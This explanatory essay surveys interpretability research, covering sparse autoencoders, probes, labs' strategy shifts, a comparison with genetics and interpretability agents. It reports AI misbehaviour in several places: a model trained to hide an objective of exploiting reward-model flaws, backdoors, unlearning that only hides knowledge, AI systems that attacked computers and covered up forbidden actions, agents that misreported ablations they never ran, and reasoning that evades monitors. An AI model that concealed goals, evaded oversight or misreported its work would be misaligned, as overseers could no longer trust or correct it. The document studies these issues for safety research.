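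They also looked for benefits that accuracy would not capture. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, an SAE latent appeared to show that some labels were wrong. By examining latents, they also found an accidental pattern in another dataset. Both discoveries would have looked like successes for the SAE if the researchers had not also tried simpler methods. Ordinary probes did about as well at making the same discoveries.

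In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in user requests. They trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on different kinds, including attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage.

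The team considered whether the SAE had learned from the wrong text, and found that training SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these probes generalised worse too. This suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, so choosing better latents from it would not have fully solved the problem.

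Results on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, were also disappointing. In 2024 Eoin Farrell and colleagues suppressed biology-related latents in a small Gemma model. This lowered its score on hazardous questions, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method.

These comparisons are good evidence that current SAEs are a poor choice for acting on a concept someone can already specify. They are weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features, because a probe has the advantage of being trained for the task. A high score for the SAEs would not have settled that question either, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries also did fairly well at probing. There is little sign that larger dictionaries would have changed the outcome, as Leask and colleagues found no single size best for detecting known properties.

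### Finding something nobody had specified

Training a probe requires examples, so researchers have to know what they are looking for, which isn't true of using a catalogue. In June 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the poor results and the successes of SAEs are consistent if SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts and bad for acting on known ones. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew the same distinction from his team's work at Google DeepMind. He thought SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but said they performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already had a concept in mind.

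Errors in searching a catalogue matter much less when researchers treat each result only as a suggestion. Suppose a catalogue has 100,000 latents, ten of which are relevant to some strange behaviour, and a test picks out all ten but also 0.1% of the others. The test returns about 110 candidates, of which about 100 are wrong. It would be useless as an automatic alarm, but a person can read 110 labels in an hour and check the promising ones by other means.

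In one discovery of this kind, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found in 2024 that some latents in Gemma 2 were active on names the model could recall facts about, and others on unfamiliar names. When they activated the latents for unfamiliar names, the model refused to answer questions about well-known people. Activating the latents for known names made it invent facts about unfamiliar people. Researchers could have trained a probe for familiarity if they had thought of it, but the idea came from the dictionary, and the interventions then supported it.

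Some other discoveries are about the text rather than the network. Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on numerical summaries of documents to find out, for example, which features of headlines attract readers. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives they tried, with much less compute. This is a success for dictionaries as a tool, but findings about headlines don't explain how a language model works.

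The best-known attempt to test discovery in a realistic setting is an auditing exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws, and it began exploiting the rest as well. The model did not reveal the hidden objective when asked about its objectives.

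Four teams who had not been told the objective had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's activations and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. SAEs were among the tools that helped. Auditors could find latents that were active when the model behaved oddly, then look up the training passages that activated them most, which led back to the invented documents.

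The exercise shows that a catalogue can help people find something they were not told about. How much it helped is unclear, because the successful teams also had the training data and could have found the same documents with an ordinary search. There were only four teams, so differences in skill could also have affected the results. If a hidden objective arose by accident, the training data would probably not contain documents describing it. Natural language autoencoders have since had some success in an automated version of such a test without access to the training data, but they do not use a catalogue.

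A stricter test of the discovery reply would be to give half the auditors a dictionary and the other half only simpler tools, such as reading transcripts, clustering them by topic and asking another model for hypotheses. If both groups found the same number of hidden problems, the reply would be much weaker. This comparison is needed because simpler methods matched Kantamneni and colleagues' discoveries.

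### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do these jobs. A catalogue of neurons takes fewer resources to make than an SAE because it doesn't require training a dictionary, although a language model still has to describe the neurons. To find a neuron for a given purpose, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They looked at the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its contribution to the model's output. Including the output avoids the mistake of choosing a steering vector by its inputs alone.

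The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or for passages similar to a description, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used for steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

The comparison with keyword search is important because keyword search, like a neuron, needs no labelled examples. A company that notices a new kind of misuse today may have no examples to train on, and could use a neuron to detect it until it does. Once there are enough examples, a trained classifier is usually the better choice. For example, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on the task, and trained classifiers called probes to detect it as it happens. For steering, the neurons' result is better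 than the SAEs' in AxBench. But prompting beat every method in AxBench that worked by adding a vector, so a method that matches trained vectors may still do worse than prompting.

The more distinctive results came from comparing models with each other. When a company trains an existing model further, each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap used this to study models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. They looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour and built auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the weights. The further training had mostly reused functions the neurons already had. SAEs make this comparison harder, because two SAEs trained separately may learn different features even if the models are identical.

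They also examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Some of the methods seemed to work rather like a backdoor. The catalogue is useful here because it helps explain the models' poor test scores, which alone would have suggested that the unlearning had worked.

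### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Partly because of these comparisons, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda and colleagues announced the change on December 1, 2025. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and judge its work by proxy tasks, which are tests that researchers can run on today's models and that should track progress on the real goal.

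The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first measuring how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. The researchers later thought they had learned little from this. They could reduce the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a given reduction would let people do. They learned far more once they asked whether SAEs helped with particular tasks. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

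A proxy task can still test understanding. For example, researchers could look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving someone, or write an input that will make the model fail if a proposed explanation is right. Both tasks involve the kind of what-if question that Woodward expects an explanation to answer. The team objects to research whose results nobody tests on any such task.

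Researchers who take the pragmatic approach, choosing methods for their success on today's tasks, may get good at the proxy and not at the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts, such as an intention to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceived people strategically. It would count heavily against the pragmatic approach if its methods kept failing on new models and a detailed knowledge of mechanisms would have let researchers foresee the failures.

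Some critics think the approach also discourages important science. In the forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, targeted improvements. Google DeepMind's researchers may explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but should then find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

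### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI answered within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing values at a few places. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing at each step, so wrong assumptions quickly become obvious. The difference would matter most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were pretending to be safe.

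Gao also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. By contrast, someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works has no idea when it will break again. One commenter added that models trained against a warning signal may learn to hide it, and that a deeper understanding might help people find and correct the cause instead.

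Gao wants explanations good enough that activations simulated from them can replace the real ones without making the model worse, and he wants circuits tested with causal scrubbing or something stricter. He doesn't defend long lists for their own sake. He wrote that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers could think of. Descriptions by Tigges and colleagues have since done much better than zero on a similar test of simulated activations, though for selected neurons and not for a whole model.

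Gao's main evidence of progress is the weight-sparse models, whose circuits involve about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, compared with 26 attention heads of 64 channels each in the indirect-object circuit. The comparison is not quite fair, as he acknowledges, because researchers built the sparse models to be easy to interpret. He hopes that researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series. His case would look much weaker if explanations of small sparse models kept improving but didn't help anyone explain ordinary models.

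A critical commenter questioned whether the goal is possible at all, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. If the goal is only to give better-supported answers than other methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. But the commenter wanted most of this research to continue, so the two sides may not disagree much about what to do.

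### The case against the mechanistic programme

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to understand AI from its smallest parts upwards was misguided. A large model's weights fill an enormous file, and they found it implausible that anyone could compress its workings into something a person could grasp without losing what matters. They thought AI researchers should study high-level properties, such as whether a model represents a statement as true, just as meteorologists predict storms without tracking molecules.

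They supported this with a history of disappointments, including saliency maps, Bolukbasi and colleagues' illusion in BERT, and SAEs. Another example was a 2023 study of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind's researchers identified important attention heads after a long investigation, but their account held up only partly when they replaced the answer letters A to D with other letters. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the team's change of course entirely foreseeable.

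The record shows that long effort often produced explanations narrower than they first seemed. It is weaker evidence that the effort can't succeed, since several of the methods were only a few years old. The compression argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's, applies better to a whole model than to a single procedure. If researchers could regularly explain single procedures in the most capable models, and use the explanations to predict failures nobody had seen, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be wrong about what matters most. Hendrycks helped develop the high-level approach that he and Hiscott recommend, and that approach needs the same tests against simple tools.

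### Potts's reply to sceptics

Chris Potts, a co-author of AxBench, has also defended the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he answers the claim that understanding is impossible by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He argues that they should therefore be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easy to run and exact. But Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor, which is also closed and deterministic, shows that these properties don't guarantee an explanation.

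Potts gives examples to answer critics who say that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what an image network responds to, which led them to a better network. The discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. These improvements came from studying particular mechanisms or failures and did not require a long catalogue, so they support analysis in general more than counting parts. They would also be much weaker evidence if trial and error would have produced the same designs.

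Potts concedes that in August 2025 he had no success story to offer on safety. That spring GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem. To judge a model's risks himself, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

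A few weeks later, researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to the kind of success he was missing. But they needed only a single vector, and Google DeepMind reports that SAEs did no better.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the main advocate of explaining networks completely by breaking them into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at levels other than that of their smallest parts.

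Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that examine activations could help if more of a model's thinking goes unwritten.

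Another reason is that some AI systems have now attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. A catalogue made in advance might help, but these questions are about one model on one occasion. Lindsey reports that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to produce, while methods that translate activations into text are making progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these methods, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

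This decision depends more on urgency than on any finding that full explanation is impossible. It would look mistaken if the new monitors missed serious problems that a detailed account of the mechanism would have revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements in their verbaliser's texts, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses the same weakness to argue that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. Investigators can't always separate the two, because they may need to understand why a model attacked a computer system before they can tell which measurement would have caught the attack.

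## How far the comparison with genetics holds

Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their priorities after only a few years of work on sparse autoencoders. Geneticists have used their catalogues for almost twenty years, so their experience might indicate what comes next. They found associations easily, and most of the well-supported ones were true, but explanations came much more slowly. Interpretability researchers can now find parts of networks easily too, so by analogy their explanations will probably also come slowly.

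The comparison with genetics is convincing only if the problems that slowed geneticists also affect people who study neural networks. Geneticists had to deal with neighbouring variants that share a signal, variants outside any gene, and slow experiments. Only some of these problems arise with neural networks.

### Biological comparisons in the literature

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), contains the best-known biological comparison. They liken training to evolution, because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. They compare features to cells, and their maps of the connections between features to a wiring diagram of the brain. They infer that progress will often depend on new tools, as it did in biology with the microscope, and that descriptive work can lead to theory. They warn against taking the comparison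 with cells too literally, because cells are well defined and features are not. Futurism quotes their colleague Josh Batson calling the work "very much a biological type of analysis", unlike maths or physics.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah makes an older comparison, likening a network's weights to a compiled program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. This gives more reason for hope than the comparison with genetics, because most compiled programs began as readable code. But nobody wrote a language model's weights, so there may be no readable version to recover.

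Naomi Saphra of Harvard University thinks researchers should study how a network develops as well as the finished network. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says some structures may be vestigial, left over from early training. For example, image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, but the classifiers perform better if researchers prevent such neurons from forming. A catalogue of the finished network would list these neurons, and their labels could all be accurate.

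Comparisons with genetics itself are rarer. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the investor Roelof Botha suggests a parallel with the Human Genome Project, in which scientists first read DNA and later learned to edit it. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, agrees and says his company thinks about the analogy a lot. Joseph Bloom, who leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute, made a narrower comparison about how research is organised. He thought that training sparse autoencoders on large models was too expensive for individual researchers and might need a joint project, as sequencing the genome did. Arcadia Science (2025) went beyond analogy and used quantitative genetics to decompose a neural network, working with simulated data.

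The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent for mapping neural networks, but less so for explaining them. It finished in 2003, and regulators approved the first treatment based on *BCL11A* twenty years later. None of these writers compares the two fields method by method, for example a latent to a variant or a probe to a polygenic score, so they offer no support for the more specific parallels that follow.

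### Variants and latents

A genetic variant associated with a disease resembles a latent that tracks a concept, since in both cases a part is correlated with something people care about. People inherit their DNA before they develop a disease, so the disease can't have caused the variant. A well-controlled association is therefore good evidence that something in that region of the genome affects the disease. With a latent, however, the text causes the activation, so a label based on activating texts is no evidence that the latent affects the output.

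Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary results in which a feature's connections to later parts of the model predicted whether the feature would steer the model's behaviour. A catalogue could include those connections alongside the labels.

A closer equivalent of a GWAS would compare many networks, as a GWAS compares many people. Saphra and her colleagues did something similar when they looked for correlations between structure and behaviour across training runs with different random starting points. Suppose a structural measure accounts for a share q² of the variation in behaviour between runs. For an even chance of detecting it, researchers need about

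n ≈ z² / q²

runs, where z is the significance threshold in standard deviations. If q² is 0.1, a single test at the 0.05 level (z = 1.96) needs about 38 runs. Testing a million latents at the GWAS threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ (z = 5.45) needs about 300. That many runs would be affordable only for small models, and researchers would also have to match latents between networks, which is hard even between two dictionaries for the same network.

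### Correlated neighbours and fine-mapping

Linkage disequilibrium and correlated features cause similar problems, because a variant or feature can appear to matter only because it occurs alongside another that does. Geneticists know why neighbouring variants are correlated, and they can measure the pattern in a population once and reuse it. Features, however, can be correlated because two topics often appear together, because one property implies another, or because the sparse autoencoder mixed them, and the pattern changes with the collection of texts.

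However, interpretability researchers can break many of these correlations themselves, whereas geneticists have to find people who carry a rare combination of neighbouring variants. For example, if latents for French poetry and "not Harry Potter" are hard to separate, a researcher can write a French poem about Harry Potter.

The simplest fine-mapping formula could mislead researchers choosing between several latents that track the same concept, because it assumes that there is exactly one cause and that it is on the list of candidates. Sequencing whole genomes makes it likely that the list includes the cause, but a dictionary of latents may not contain the direction the network uses. Suppose three latents have Bayes factors of 900, 80 and 20. The formula gives the first a probability of 900/1,000, or 0.90. If the network uses a direction that no latent matches, and that direction would have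 a Bayes factor of 9,000, the first latent's probability should be 900/10,000, or 0.09, but researchers who had not found that direction would still report 0.90.

The assumption that a behaviour has a single cause can also fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes between data that fit many explanations and networks that contain several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It recommends restricting the allowed explanations in the first case and making more targeted interventions in the second. A method that divides the probability among rival causes would be misleading if two of them both produced the behaviour.

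### Experiments and predictions

The closest match is between CRISPR experiments and interventions on activations, because in both cases researchers change a part and observe the result. Interventions on networks are cleaner in that researchers can run the same prompt with and without the change, whereas nobody can observe the same person with and without a genetic variant.

Interventions on features are also less natural than the variants in a GWAS, which occur in living people, as do their estimated effects. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation, a value that those features never take in normal use. The model's response shows what the features can do, but it may exaggerate their usual effects.

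Polygenic scores and linear probes also match well, since both are weighted sums that predict without a known mechanism. Both may fail when the correlations they depend on change, as the height score did in people of other ancestries. However, Google DeepMind's probes for harmful requests still worked on unfamiliar kinds of request.

### Advantages on each side

Interpretability researchers have far better access to what they study than geneticists do. Ho points out that they can see every neuron, weight and attention pattern, while neuroscientists struggle to get any signal from a single neuron. Researchers can also repeat a network's runs exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Unlike geneticists, who can't redesign people to make them easier to study, they can train models whose steps are easier to trace, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse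 circuits* (2025) describes.

Interventions are also fast. If each took one second, a single machine could test every latent in a dictionary of a million in under twelve days. Testing every pair would take about 16,000 years, and pairs matter when one part can compensate for the loss of another. Speed therefore helps much more with finding the effects of single latents than with working out how they combine.

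Geneticists have shared units. A position in the genome means the same thing in every laboratory, so a team in Japan can check a variant that a team in Britain reported. But sparse autoencoders, as Bloom notes, are specific to a model. Even when two are trained on the same model, latent 5,000 in one has no particular relation to latent 5,000 in the other.

Geneticists also agree on thresholds with a known rate of false hits, and they expect other teams to reproduce a finding in different people. The rate of false hits at a label score of 0.8 is unknown unless researchers run null tests to estimate it.

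The human genome also changes very little during a scientist's career. Sixteen years of work on *BCL11A* was worthwhile because patients still had the gene at the end. Developers replace language models every few months, so an explanation that took only two years to work out might describe a model that few people still used. The explanation would still be useful if later models had the same mechanism, but researchers would have to check whether they did.

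### The cost of each explanation

The analogy suggests that researchers will explain mechanisms one at a time, and that explaining them won't get easier as discovering them does. This fits the history of genetics fairly well. Wenz and colleagues write that follow-up experiments have progressed much more slowly than the discovery of associated regions. Some variants are easier to explain than others. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* describes a variant linked to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, that alters the protein made by the gene *ATG16L1*. Cells with the altered protein are worse at clearing bacteria. The change in the protein helped researchers identify the gene, a clue they lacked with *FTO*.

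Even in genetics, some of the work after discovery has become easier. Wenz and colleagues combined data on gene activity and on how accessible DNA is in liver cells to produce specific hypotheses for 157 regions linked to blood fats. They still call for experiments to confirm such hypotheses. The prediction is therefore more plausible for confirmed explanations than for proposed ones.

Early explanations of networks also took a lot of work. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for prompts of only tens of words. AI agents might greatly reduce that work, because they can plan experiments, write code and run it. Chenhao Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, not a laboratory.

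### Agents that run the experiments

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small circuits. The circuits came from written programs, so the researchers knew what each of the 163 parts did. HyVE examines a part, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test that role by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the proposed role, HyVE tries another.

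With the best of four language models, HyVE chose the right role from five types for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common type. Its written descriptions scored lower, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1. It correctly described the overall task for up to 83% of the circuits, but it also received examples of inputs and outputs and could have inferred some tasks from those alone. In a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, HyVE explained 8 of 10 parts correctly.

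Most failures came in testing the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but the ability to choose a test that could refute a hypothesis may be harder to improve.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent explain the parts of six published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per part, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the experts'. But a model given a fixed set of experimental results did about as well, so letting the agent choose its experiments brought no consistent gain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, found that an agent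 improved on one-shot labels when it tested competing hypotheses about single features.

Agreement with experts is also an unreliable measure. Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent had memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The experts may also have been wrong in some cases. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues instead propose testing whether parts described as having the same function are interchangeable in the network.

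These experiments are cheap. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) lists costs for a related job, in which agents build transparent models instead of explaining existing ones. Thirty-four runs with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $449, or about $13 each, excluding the computing power to run the models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had ten agent set-ups search a dictionary for features on 20 tasks, three times each, for a total of 600 investigations. It tests, among other things, whether the chosen features change what the model writes.

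Checking explanations may remain expensive. If an agent produces an explanation for $13 and a researcher spends a day checking it, at a cost of $500, making the agent free would reduce the total by less than 3%. Tan reports that agents sometimes claim to have done ablations that their code doesn't contain. His team built another agent to check such work, for example by rerunning experiments, but he says researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate the checking agents.

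*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that automated interpretability assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck. Evidence from agents suggests that validation is becoming the bottleneck. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is hopeful about automating interpretability research, but its argument depends on being able to verify progress automatically. Interventions make that possible for some claims, because an agent can predict the result of an intervention and another program can run the intervention to check the prediction.

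Goodfire is more optimistic and expects "scaling laws" that would let researchers predictably turn computing power into more interpretable models. If that happens, the prediction from genetics will be wrong about the resources required. So far it looks wrong about the resources needed to run experiments, but still plausible about those needed to produce confirmed explanations. Its claim that the work proceeds case by case also looks right, since HyVE and Haklay and colleagues' agent each analyse one part of one known circuit at a time.

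Agents also make cataloguing easier. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude working overnight on an artificial benchmark, and it raised a sparse autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.95. Explanations could therefore become much easier to produce and still fall further behind the catalogues.

### Prediction before explanation

Genetics also suggests that catalogues will be useful for prediction before they lead to explanations, as the height catalogue was. Ho makes a similar point about steam engines, which people used widely before they understood thermodynamics, although some exploded.

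Interpretability researchers have predicted and controlled models without explaining them, but mostly with probes and steering vectors rather than catalogues. This is probably because a polygenic score uses measured variants, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations. Someone who wants a prediction can train a probe on the activations themselves, without a catalogue.

Sparse autoencoders have been more useful for suggesting what to study. In that respect they are more like the GWAS that led researchers to *BCL11A* than like a polygenic score. Catalogues of neurons, such as the ones Shone and Dunlap used to detect harmful text, may fit the prediction better, since neuron activations are part of the network's own computation.
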